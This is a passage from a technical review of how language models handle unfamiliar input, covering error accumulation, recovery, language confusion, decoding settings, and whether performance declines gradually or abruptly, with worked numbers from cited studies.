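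Suppose the program makes mistakes on an average fraction e of the steps along the expert's path. If mistakes had no lasting effect, it would make about eT of them over T steps. Ross and Bagnell prove that its total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as eT². The chance of leaving the expert's path at some point during the T steps is at most eT, and leaving it can spoil at most T steps.

Suppose a model generates T = 100 steps and, until it makes a mistake, has a chance e = 0.001 of making one at each step. The chance that it makes any mistake is then at most 10%, and a mistake can lead to at most 100 wrong steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most 10, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no lasting effect.

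It takes an extreme case to reach 10. The program would have to run a 10% risk at the first step and no risk afterwards, which still averages 0.001 per step, and a mistake at the start would have to spoil everything. If the risk is the same at every step and a mistake spoils all the later ones, the expected number of wrong steps is about 4.9. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example in which the expected number is

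T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)) / (4e) + 1/2,

or about 4.7 here. This is what happens if a mistake reverses every later answer until another mistake reverses them back. For small e, both this figure and the 4.9 still grow with the square of T.

The theorem assumes that the loss at each step is between 0 and 1 and that e is measured in situations on the expert's path. It gives an upper limit, which a program approaches only if it can't recover from mistakes. The theory also fits text imperfectly, because there is rarely only one correct next token. For example, a model that writes "large" where the original has "big" has left the expert's path without making a mistake.

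If recovery is possible, the limit is much lower. Ross and colleagues prove that the program makes at most ueT extra wrong steps, where u is the most wrong steps that one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. In this version, e is the error rate in the situations the program reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. If a mistake adds at most three wrong steps, the limit in the example falls from 10 to 0.3.

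To keep that error rate low, Ross and colleagues let the program run, ask the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, and add the answers to the training data. This method, DAgger, teaches the program to get back onto the road.

### Is quadratic growth unavoidable without an expert?

No expert corrects the model's own text during pretraining, so the older theory suggested that long outputs would be a serious problem. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this theory was too pessimistic. They analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which language models also use. If the expert always acts the same way in a given situation and the program uses the same parameters at every step, the upper limit on how much worse the program does than the expert grows only in proportion to T. In small text-generation experiments, performance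 also depended little on length, though the results were less clear-cut than in their tests on games and simulated robots.

Human writing is less predictable than this kind of expert. For experts that act partly at random, Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth can still be unavoidable in the worst case, but growth can be linear if mistakes can be recovered from.

None of this guarantees good output from an unfamiliar prompt. The theory assumes that the program starts from the same distribution of situations as the expert did in the training data. A request for text in Jinghpaw breaks that assumption because the prompt itself is unfamiliar.

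### Can models recover from their own mistakes?

To test whether errors build up, He et al. trained a 16-layer language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either real text or text it had written itself. If errors accumulated, the continuations of its own text should have been worse, and the gap should have grown as the passage got longer.

The automatic scores were only about 1% better when the model continued real text than when it continued its own, and this gap did not grow meaningfully as the passage lengthened from 20 to 60 words. After the longest passages, human raters rated the quality of continuations of real text 3.61 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.59 for continuations of the model's own text.

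Heavier damage to the text lowered performance more. When He and colleagues replaced 30% of the tokens in the real text with random ones, performance fell by about 10%. They also shuffled the words of a passage and let the model write before scoring it. The longer it wrote, the closer its score came to normal.

This is good evidence that small mistakes don't automatically turn into gibberish, but the model may become fluent again without returning to the subject. After the random words that led to "New Canterbury City", it wrote about a politician who had died of "mild cancer of the left foot". The tests also used the same kind of text as the training data, so the model wasn't dealing with unfamiliar material.

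Mistakes had more lasting effects in a task with only one right answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong.

The more errors there were in the history, the worse the models did at turn 100. The scoring checked whether the model had correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying over a wrong total does not fully explain the decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them worse.

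One explanation is that the models treat their earlier answers as examples of how to do the task. In-context learning would then lead to more mistakes, because another mistake is a plausible continuation of a history full of them. Story-like text may be less affected, since it can continue in many acceptable ways.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct answers made these models less likely to continue the existing pattern. Their reasoning also didn't refer to their previous answers. Deleting old turns from the conversation also helped models that didn't reason, which supports the idea that the visible mistakes were part of the problem.

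The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that a written counter stayed reliable where Sinha and colleagues' running sum failed, since the counter only requires adding one. Neither experiment tests unfamiliar input, because the prompt contains all the information the model needs. A model that has to recall a rare word at each step will probably make more mistakes from the start.

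### Recovery in reasoning models

Reasoning models can sometimes detect that their own text has gone wrong. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the written reasoning of nine open models with false statements, random characters, unrelated text and other changes. They did this at five points in each solution and had the model continue each altered version eight times.

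Most of the models still usually reached the right answer. In one case, the researchers inserted a Wikipedia passage about slavery into a problem about a two-digit number. The model wrote "Wait, hold on", identified the passage as irrelevant and went back to the problem.

Recovery depended more on the model than on the text it had to continue. QwQ-32B recovered in 97% of cases when it took over disrupted reasoning from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the smaller model took over from QwQ-32B, it recovered in 67%.

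Expressions of doubt seemed to help models recover. Adding the word "Wait" after an unrelated passage near the start of the reasoning increased the recovery rate by an average of 20.5 percentage points on logic problems. For most other kinds of disruption, it helped by a few points at most. Recovery also made the reasoning longer, and inserting Wikipedia text more than tripled its average length. A model may use the extra length to check its work, so length alone is not evidence of repetition loops.

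Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models had already solved, so they left out the cases where unfamiliarity matters most. A model can detect a stray passage about slavery with little knowledge of the problem it is solving, but detecting a wrong Guarani verb requires knowledge of the correct one.

A model can reach the correct final answer without correcting an earlier mistake. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models corrected an inserted error in 27% of continuations. In others, they left the error uncorrected and still got the right answer, or carried it through to a wrong one.

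Inserted errors may also be easier for a model to recover from than its own errors, to which it assigns higher probability. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) instead cut off a model's own incorrect solutions at various points and trained the model to continue from there. This made the model better at recovering from early mistakes. As with DAgger, the training data included situations that result from the model's own errors.

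### Unfamiliar domains and the first few words

Wang and Sennrich connected self-induced shift directly to unfamiliar input. They tested their medical translation model on medical text and on four other kinds of text: computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Bilingual evaluators judged whether the translations were fluent and whether they matched the source. They found that 1–2% of the medical sample and 33–35% of the rest were fluent or partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

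To see why, Wang and Sennrich compared the probability that the model gave to each word of the correct translation with the probability it gave to each word of a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the model gave clearly higher probability to the correct translation only for the first few words. After that, it gave about the same probability to the words of the unrelated sentence, once that sentence's earlier words were in place.

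The source text therefore had little influence after the opening, so it was unlikely to bring a model that started badly back to the subject. The pattern was similar on medical text, but the model favored the correct opening much more strongly there, so it was less likely to start badly. This pattern resembles the extreme case of the quadratic bound, in which all the risk comes at the start and the program never recovers.

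They then trained the model further on its own translations. For each German sentence, the model generated several candidates and learned to favour those closer to a human translation. This method avoids self-induced shift because the model trains on its own output. The share of unrelated translations fell from 33% to 26% in one version of the model and from 35% to 29% in another.

Self-induced shift therefore seems to cause some of the problem, but most of the unrelated translations remained. The extra training also rewards the quality of whole translations, so the improvement may not come entirely from reducing the shift. These were small models trained only to translate, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

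Studies of newer models can hide such failures if researchers remove them before scoring. Lin and colleagues discarded translations that contained extra notes, repeated the English source or mixed languages. Judging by their figures, they removed about 15% of GPT-4's translations and 5% of Llama 2's. They don't say how many had each problem, and some of the copying came from their prompt, which told Llama 2 to repeat the source. Still, scoring only the remaining translations would make both models look more reliable than they were.

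### Answering in the wrong language

Off-target output is easier to measure than unrelated content, because a program can usually identify the language of a line. Marchisio and colleagues built a benchmark of 7,100 prompts in 15 languages. Some prompts are in the language that the answer should use, while others ask in English for an answer in another language. An answer passes only if every line is in the right language:

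| Model | Prompt and answer in the same language | English prompt, answer in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| Command R+ (updated) | 99.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |

Llama 3 passed only 31% of the time in German, a common language on the web. Across six languages, including Arabic and Korean, the pretrained version passed 95% of the time, compared with 12% after post-training. The test doesn't measure the quality of the answers, but the pretrained model could clearly stay in the right language.

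The likely cause is post-training mostly on English examples. The German prompts were familiar from pretraining but unusual among the examples of how to answer a question. Marchisio and colleagues tested this by further training the pretrained version of Command R. On prompts that should be answered in the same language, its pass rate was 86%. Training on English examples alone lowered that to 78%, while training on a mix with just 10% multilingual examples raised it to 98%.

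*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B, which had no multilingual post-training, often switched languages, mostly to English. Chen, Li and colleagues linked the pattern of confusion to similarities between languages in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024). That would fit ChatGPT's tendency to replace Javanese or Sundanese with a related language.

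A model can therefore write in the wrong language because its post-training favours English or because it doesn't know the right language well enough. More multilingual examples of how to answer can fix the first problem fairly easily, but the second requires the model to learn the language. Llama 3.1's scores show how quickly a developer can improve a model's performance in common languages, but the benchmark includes no language as rare as Guarani. Language mixing also persisted in the more recent safety tests by Vij and colleagues.

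### What decoding settings can change

Lowering the temperature reduces accidental language switches. When Marchisio and colleagues ran Command R at a temperature of 1, 86.5% of its answers had no stray English words, excluding answers with whole lines in the wrong language. At a temperature of 0, where the program always picks the most likely token, the share rose to 97.2%. In Japanese, it rose from 74.5% to 96.9%. Changing the nucleus threshold at a temperature of 0.3 made little difference, perhaps because the low temperature had already removed most of the unlikely tokens.

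Beam search keeps several partial answers, rather than choosing one token at a time, and continues those with the highest overall probability. The number it keeps is the beam size. Beam search helped Command R avoid isolated English words, since a sentence with a stray word usually has a lower overall probability.

But a larger beam can make a failure worse if the model finds a thoroughly wrong answer plausible. When prompts asked in English for another language, increasing the beam size from 1 to 10 lowered Command R's pass rate from 74% to 68%. Wang and Sennrich found the same problem with unrelated translations of unfamiliar text:

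| Beam size | Standard training | With training on its own translations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |

A medical warning may start with a less likely word than the correct translation does, so a program that keeps only one option will often reject it. A wide beam, which keeps many options, retains the warning long enough for the very predictable words that follow to make up for the less likely first word.

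Searching for probable text can also cause repetition. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rises each time the model repeats it, so a loop becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts. Their unicorn story was in ordinary English, so a loop alone doesn't show that the input was unfamiliar. A higher temperature makes a loop easier to leave, but it also makes the model choose more of the unlikely tokens that cause other failures.

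A repetition penalty fixes loops more directly by lowering the logits of tokens that have already appeared, so that other tokens eventually become more likely. But it also penalizes repetition that belongs in the text. A clinical summary may need to repeat a drug's name, and a Brainfuck program that prints the letter A can begin with eight plus signs. If the model hasn't learned how to continue the text, the penalty may just replace the loop with fluent nonsense.

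All these settings work with probabilities the model has already calculated. Suppose a model gives the correct Guarani word a probability of 20% and a Spanish word 30%. At a temperature of 0, the program will always choose the Spanish word, so its output will be consistent but wrong, while ordinary sampling would choose the Guarani word one time in five. If the model has never learned the Guarani word, it is unlikely to produce it at any setting.

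In Qian and Scherrer's translation tests, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 made translations clearly worse for every language pair, and lowering it to 0 slightly improved nearly all of them. But even at 0, most of the models remained weak in languages such as Tamil and Khmer.

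## Whether performance declines gradually or abruptly

In their survey, Tamang and colleagues argue that language models withstand mild covariate shift because of their extensive training data, but can fail suddenly under severe shift, such as a change of language or a move to highly specialised jargon. They add that the problem is clearest in zero-shot settings, where nothing in the prompt has prepared the model for the style.

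They give no source for the sentence about abrupt decline. For the remark about zero-shot settings, they cite *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), which addresses a different question. In that paper, "zero-shot" means that the model had no training on the task, not that the text was unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues trained six combinations of model design and training objective, each on 168 billion tokens of web text, and tested them on about 30 tasks. Straight after pretraining, a GPT-style design did best, averaging 44.2% on one set of tasks where guessing would score 32.9%. After further training on many other tasks, a different design did best.

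Wang and colleagues never varied how far the test text was from the training text, so their results can't show how performance changes with distance. One side finding suggests that style matters. GPT-3's developers had worded their prompts to look like ordinary text for the model to continue, and those prompts gave higher scores than the average of a more varied set written by volunteers. The difference was largest for GPT-style models with no further training. But the developers had also tuned their prompts for high scores, which may explain part of the difference.

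Tamang and colleagues also point to WILDS, a 2021 benchmark on which models did substantially worse outside the domain they were trained on. Comparing one familiar data set with one unfamiliar one measures performance at only two points, so it can't show whether the decline between them is gradual or abrupt.

### Averages can hide sudden failures

Bafna and colleagues measured many levels of shift with their artificial languages and found a roughly linear decline on average but unpredictable results for single sentences. These findings are compatible because abrupt failures at different levels of shift can average out to a gradual decline. Suppose a model translates each of 100 sentences perfectly until a certain share of that sentence's words has changed, then fails completely. If those shares are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average score falls in a straight line.

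Average performance falls abruptly only when many inputs fail at about the same degree of shift. This could happen if they all depend on the same thing, such as a syntax rule that every program in a language must follow. A developer who looks at average scores may therefore see a gradual decline even when a doctor who needs one letter translated sees an abrupt failure.

### Why mild shifts often do little damage

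A mildly unfamiliar input is usually unfamiliar in only some respects. A doctor's hurried email may combine medical terms with typing errors in a way the model has never seen, but textbooks contain the terms and web forums contain the errors. A model trained on trillions of tokens of varied text has probably learned to handle most parts of such an input separately.

Language is also redundant, meaning a sentence often gives the same information more than once. In "She have took two tablets yesterday", the verb is wrong, but "yesterday" still places the event in the past. "Th ptnt hs a fvr" is readable without most of its vowels.

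When a word is completely new, the context can limit what it might mean. In "Give the child one glimp of syrup, using the spoon provided", the made-up word "glimp" must be an amount, and probably a spoonful.

Redundancy can also explain why a larger shift does disproportionate damage. Suppose a phrase has two equally common readings, and three independent clues each favour the right one by 5 to 1. The odds multiply, so removing the clues one at a time has this effect:

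| Clues left | Odds of the right reading | Probability | Loss from removing the last clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 to 1 | 99% | – |
| 2 | 25 to 1 | 96% | 3 points |
| 1 | 5 to 1 | 83% | 13 points |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 33 points |

This curve has no sudden drop, but it matches much of what Tamang and colleagues describe, because the first change lowers performance only a little and the last lowers it a lot. Real clues overlap, and a model may not combine them this way. The pattern would still fit BLOOMZ's trouble with Awadhi sentences that had several unfamiliar words close together.

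### Tests of mild shift

Early benchmarks mostly paired a familiar data set with others for the same task. In *GLUE-X* (2022), GPT-3.5's performance fell by 11.5% on the unfamiliar sets. People's performance fell by 7.8%, which suggests the unfamiliar sets were also somewhat harder.

BOSS, a 2023 benchmark, covers five tasks, including judging sentiment and answering questions about a passage. Each task has one familiar data set and three unfamiliar ones, according to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). Yuan (2023) reported in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Robustness in NLP* that small models trained for one task did better on the familiar sets, while large language models given examples in the prompt did better on the unfamiliar ones. Both kinds of model still had difficulties.

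Larger models also performed better when the examples in the prompt came from a different source than the test. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) put film reviews from one collection in the prompt and tested models on reviews from another. The answer labels had no helpful meaning, so the models had to learn from the examples what each label stood for. Small models lost up to 36%, while larger ones scored 90–93%. By the end of 2023, many older pairs of data sets were no longer useful tests. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) tested 19 models and found that, on many classification pairs, the best model scored over 90% on familiar data and about the same on unfamiliar data.

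Mild shifts still lowered the scores of more recent reasoning models. *ThinkBench* (2025) created new versions of existing reasoning questions, and every model tested did somewhat worse on them, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. For most models, the drop was much larger on pre-2024 problems than on 2024 problems from the same mathematics competition. *ThinkBench* attributes this to older problems having leaked into the training data. Some of the decline therefore came from inflated original scores rather than difficulty with the new versions.

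Research from this period also complicates the remark about zero-shot use. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022) cites evidence from image classification and question answering that zero-shot use improves average robustness. The comparison there is with training a model on a familiar data set, which can teach it patterns that fail on other data. Tamang and colleagues are concerned with a model that has seen nothing in the new style. Both could be right, since a zero-shot model doesn't learn those misleading patterns but also has no examples of the new style to learn from.

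### What the 73% loss rate means

The strongest apparent evidence against resilience comes from Seegmiller and Preum, who reported in April 2026 that models lost 73% of the time on average to versions tuned on the test group's own prompts. They divided 479,000 English conversations into 12 periods, nine locations and eight types of user (by how early they started and how often they wrote). They used three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and compared answers to 100 prompts for each pairing.

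They measured the shift with MAUVE, a score computed by sorting prompts into clusters based on the model's internal representations, then comparing how the two groups are distributed among the clusters. A score near 1 means the groups are very similar, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap.

| How the groups differed | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
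| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Randomly chosen | 0.96 | – | – | – |

The average of 73% combines one fairly even result with two very one-sided ones. A shift in time reduced performance only slightly, although the prompts had changed considerably. Measured by MAUVE, prompts differed slightly less between user types than between periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high for the shift in user type, so the measured amount of shift can't explain the difference between these two results. One likely reason is that both models in the time comparisons were trained on prompts from the early months, so they had more in common.

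The table has no results for random groups because Seegmiller and Preum measured the shift between them but did not report a loss rate. Two models tuned on random groups should win about equally often. Without that check, a win rate of 1–2%, which is surprisingly low for two versions of the same model, is hard to interpret. Some of the location shift may also be a change of language, since one of the supposedly English prompts from Paris is in French.

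The study is good evidence that, at least for small models, the choice of tuning prompts affects which answers GPT-4o picks as better. The 73% loss rate doesn't measure how much worse the losing answers were, so it isn't evidence that a moderate shift removes 73% of a model's ability.

The time comparisons are the most useful for judging whether performance declines gradually or abruptly, because they cover gaps of many sizes. Both the shift and the loss rate tended to increase as the gap grew, so the decline looks more gradual than abrupt.

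### Is it the shift or a harder test?

A model's score can fall on a new kind of text because the text is unfamiliar or because the test is harder for everyone. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate these causes with two measures:

source drop = (score on the source domain) − (score after the shift)

target drop = (score of a model trained on the target domain) − (score after the shift).

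Suppose a model trained on book reviews scores 90 on book reviews and 75 on kitchen reviews, a source drop of 15. If a model trained on kitchen reviews would score 80 on kitchen reviews, the target drop is only 5, and the other 10 points reflect a harder test. If it would score 70 instead, the target drop is −5. The book-trained model is then better at kitchen reviews than the model trained on them, and its 15-point source drop comes entirely from the harder test.

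A target drop can also occur when the score does not fall. A model trained on a hard domain that scores 70 there and 75 on an easy one seems to have no problem, but training on the easy domain might have raised its score there to 80.

Calderon and colleagues measured source and target drops in more than 14,000 topic shifts, using 18 models and seven tasks. For the larger RoBERTa model, the average drop in question answering was only 0.3 points, but the average score for judging opinions about particular product features fell from 73 to 49. GPT-4, with four examples in the prompt, had a worst source drop of 11 points in ordinary sentiment analysis but a worst target drop of only 2. For opinions about product features, its worst source drop was 29 points and its worst target drop was 7.

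Depending on the task, differences in difficulty between domains explained 71–99% of the variation in source drop and 25–55% in target drop for models given examples in the prompt. The average source and target drops are equal if every domain serves as both source and target. But many benchmarks only measure shifts from easy tests to hard ones, which makes models look less robust than they are.

The results in *Whispers of Doubt* show how misleading a source drop can be. Three versions of T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, took the same reading test, called DROP:

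| Training data | Score on similar questions | Score on DROP | Source drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 94 | 65 | 28 |
| Natural Questions | 72 | 67 | 4 |
| NewsQA | 23 | 35 | −12 |

The first two versions did almost equally well on DROP, although one had a source drop seven times as large as the other's. The version trained on NewsQA did by far the worst on DROP, even though it had the smallest source drop and so looks the most robust by that measure.

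When Calderon and colleagues tested models with examples in the prompt, they changed the topic of the examples, not the model's training data. GPT-4's training data probably included plenty of reviews of every kind of product. Its small target drops therefore show that examples on the wrong topic did little harm, not how well it would handle text unlike anything in its training data. Seegmiller and Preum come closer to measuring a target drop for training data, but they count lost comparisons instead of points.

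Nobody can measure the target drop for a language like Jinghpaw, because measuring it would require a model trained on far more Jinghpaw text than exists online. Researchers have to compare the model's score with something else, such as people's scores or its own score on the same problems in a familiar form. GPT-5.4's perfect score in Python showed that the EsoLang-Bench problems were easy, but it didn't show how well a model with plenty of Brainfuck training would write Brainfuck.

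### Where sharp drops come from

A sharp drop can have at least four causes, and more than one can apply to the same result.

If an answer depends on a fact or word that never appeared in training, and nothing else in the input reveals it, the model can only guess. Performance on a single question can therefore fall all the way to guessing, but accuracy over many questions usually declines gradually. In Kandpal and colleagues' tests, for example, accuracy rose with the number of relevant training documents.

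Suppose a model chooses between two words at a temperature of 0, and unfamiliar input lowers the right word's probability from 51% to 49%. The model's internal state has barely changed, but it now always picks the wrong word, and self-induced shift can then spoil the rest of the answer. The kind of failure can also change as a model makes more mistakes. In code, it may go from writing programs with faulty logic to programs that can't start, as in the two types of failure on EsoLang-Bench.

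On some tasks, skill is useful only above a minimum level. For example, advising Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate Brainfuck with Python didn't help until the model also had a library of working parts.

Finally, the scoring method can turn a gradual decline into a sharp one. Suppose an answer counts only if all its tokens are right, and each token has the same independent probability p of being right. An answer of n tokens then succeeds with probability pⁿ:

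| Accuracy per token | All 10 tokens right | All 100 tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |

When accuracy per token falls from 99.9% to 99%, the success rate on the long answer falls from 90% to 37%. At 95% accuracy per token, success is almost impossible. A test that gave credit for each correct token would show a mild decline, from 99.9% to 95%.

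Real errors are rarely independent. If the 5% of wrong tokens were all in 5% of the answers, the other 95% of answers would be perfect. Self-induced shift makes errors cluster in this way, so the formula can exaggerate the drop. The formula also counts any difference from the expected answer as an error, although a translation or program can usually be right in more than one form.

### Is a sudden change only an artefact of scoring?

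Researchers have debated a similar question about improvement, whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Performance on these abilities stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then rises well above chance.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their evidence that exact-match scores jump while the probability the model gives to the correct tokens changes smoothly. The table above shows how this can happen.

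*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined whether accuracy's all-or-nothing scoring causes abrupt improvements. It tested copies of models saved during pretraining on multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese, measuring accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each option's predicted probability and its true value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A perfect prediction scores 0, and giving each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75. All three measures began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the threshold. The threshold may partly reflect the models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, which would affect all three measures at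 once.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained copies of the same model from different random starting points and scored each copy on an addition test by its loss on the token it predicted worst. This score is continuous but, like exact match, is poor if even one token is badly wrong. The copies still fell into separate clusters, so some had learned the skill and others hadn't. The share of copies that succeed could grow gradually even if each copy either has the skill or lacks it.

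*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. This is evidence of a real change inside the model, but it comes from small models and measures general properties of the text rather than success at a task.

Schaeffer and colleagues' point about scoring applies directly to unfamiliar input, because the arithmetic is the same whether accuracy per token rises with training or falls as the input becomes less familiar. The evidence for thresholds applies less well, because those studies compared models at different sizes or stages of training and did not test one model on increasingly unfamiliar text. Still, if a skill appears only once a model predicts text well enough, it might disappear on text that the model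 predicts badly.

A drop that comes from scoring can still matter to the user. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues do not reject all-or-nothing metrics. A program with one wrong character may not run, so exact success is the right measure for someone who needs to use it. Partial credit is a better measure for a reader who wants the gist of a foreign news story. It is best to report both, since the difference between them shows how much of the drop is due to scoring.

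### Rare tasks and improbable answers

Ciphers give one of the clearest examples of a sharp drop in performance between nearly identical tasks. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "dbu" with a shift of 1. The same method decodes a shift of 12 and a shift of 13, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common because people use it online to hide spoilers.

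In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on all 25 shifts. It decoded at least 50% of the sentences for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and less than 3% for each of the others. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests it had learned a more general method, but its accuracy also peaked at 13.

McCoy and colleagues studied five models on 11 tasks and separated three kinds of probability. These are some of GPT-4's results:

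| What varied | Task | More probable version | Less probable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Translating into Pig Latin, or into an invented variant | 42% | 23% |
| Output | Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Output | Swapping "a", "an" or "the" with the word before | 83% | 2% |
| Input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

The probability of the task and of the output had large effects, while the probability of the input had little or no effect on most tasks. The exception was giving a public figure's date of birth, where the probability of the input did matter. A model can reverse a strange sentence with the same method it uses for an ordinary one, but it can't work out a birthday from a name. This supports the idea that mild shifts reduce performance only slightly when a general method is enough.

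McCoy and colleagues found that input probability had a weak effect, but they measured only the probability of the text that the model had to process. The input also includes the instructions and the answer so far, so a rare task or an improbable answer makes it unfamiliar too. Covariate shift may therefore matter more than the weak effect suggests.

Bayes' rule helps explain why improbable answers are harder:

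P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output).

When a model can decode a cipher accurately, only the correct sentence fits the ciphertext, so how common that sentence is makes no difference. When its decoding is less reliable, several sentences remain possible and the model picks the most common one. For example, GPT-4 changed "their names were chanted for security reasons" to "their names were changed for security reasons". When GPT-4 could barely decode a cipher at all, how common a sentence was could determine the output entirely. It decoded a sentence about a university professor, written with a shift of 10, as "To be or not to be, that is the question".

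All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains only part of the drop. It marks a whole answer wrong for a one-letter mistake like "changed" for "chanted", but the line from Shakespeare has nothing to do with the original. The failures had changed from correcting an unusual word to substituting a familiar sentence.

Performance declined more gradually on Pig Latin, which has several versions that differ only in what they add to words beginning with a vowel. McCoy and colleagues counted mentions of each version in a large text collection and found 68 for "-way", 46 for "-ay", 26 for "-yay" and 8 for "-hay". They also included "-say", which had none. The models' accuracy at encoding sentences broadly followed these counts, even though the versions treat most words identically. The cipher results may look more abrupt partly because the three most common shifts appear far more often than the rest.

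GPT-4 scored substantially higher on ciphers when asked to reason step by step, but it still did better with common shifts and probable sentences. McCoy and colleagues expected code to remove these differences, since a short Python program handles every shift equally well.

Newer models show similar tendencies on other tasks. GPT-5.2 often read idioms figuratively when the context was literal, so it too favoured the more common answer. GPT-5.4 did far worse in the rare languages of EsoLang-Bench than in Python until it could write and run its own code. Unlike the gap between cipher shifts of 12 and 13, this gap doesn't isolate the effect of task frequency, because the rare languages are also harder. Repeating the cipher test on a current model, with and without code, and scoring each letter as well as each sentence, would show whether accuracy still drops sharply at rare shifts.

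## What examples and reference material in the prompt can repair

A zero-shot prompt can leave a lot for the model to infer. Suppose a doctor pastes in "Pt c/o SOB, ?PE" and asks for a version the patient can read. The model has to work out the task (expand the abbreviations or explain the problem), the length and format of the answer, and how formal it should sound. It also has to know that "SOB" means shortness of breath and that "PE" probably means a blood clot in the lungs, not a physical examination. A solved example based on another note would show the task, format and tone. But it would explain "PE" only if the other note contained it, so the model might also need a glossary.

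### Selecting a task or learning a new one

Solved examples could help a model select a task it learned in pretraining, or they could teach it a new one. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) develops the first explanation. In its illustration, the prompt gives "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" as examples, then ends with "Marie Curie was". Pretraining text contains many short biographies that give a nationality after a name. Each example is further evidence that the prompt follows this pattern, so "Polish" becomes the most likely continuation.

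Xie and colleagues call such a pattern a concept. The prediction is an average over every concept the model knows:

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt).

Suppose a wrong concept starts out 100 times as likely as the right one, but each example is four times as likely under the right one. The wrong concept still leads 100 to 64 after three examples, but the right one leads 256 to 100 after four. If the right concept started with zero probability, no number of examples could make it more likely, just as no importance weight can correct for inputs outside the training support.

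A list of unrelated examples doesn't look like ordinary text, which makes the concept harder to identify. Xie and colleagues prove that a model can still identify the concept if each example gives enough information about it to outweigh this mismatch. They also trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with more examples and with longer ones, but in-context learning failed on concepts that were not in the training text. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, perhaps because the unusual format interfered with prediction.

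In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues found more evidence for selection. They gave six models 16 examples of tasks such as judging sentiment, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores generally fell by no more than 5 percentage points. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the model what kind of text, labels and format to expect.

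The models had already learned to judge sentiment, so they didn't need correct labels. But larger models also did well on film reviews with arbitrary labels, and GPT-4o correctly interpreted ten invented expressions from their definitions. Both results are hard to explain if examples can only select a task the model has already learned.

*A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment by Raventós and colleagues that links the two accounts. Models trained on a small set of linear functions chose among those functions, while models trained on a larger set could fit new ones. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), another survey, cites a study in which models even generalised to new classes of function. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends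 the Bayesian account to large models. The two accounts may be less opposed than they look, since a model that has learned a whole family of tasks could select a member it has never seen.

### Covariate shift in linear regression

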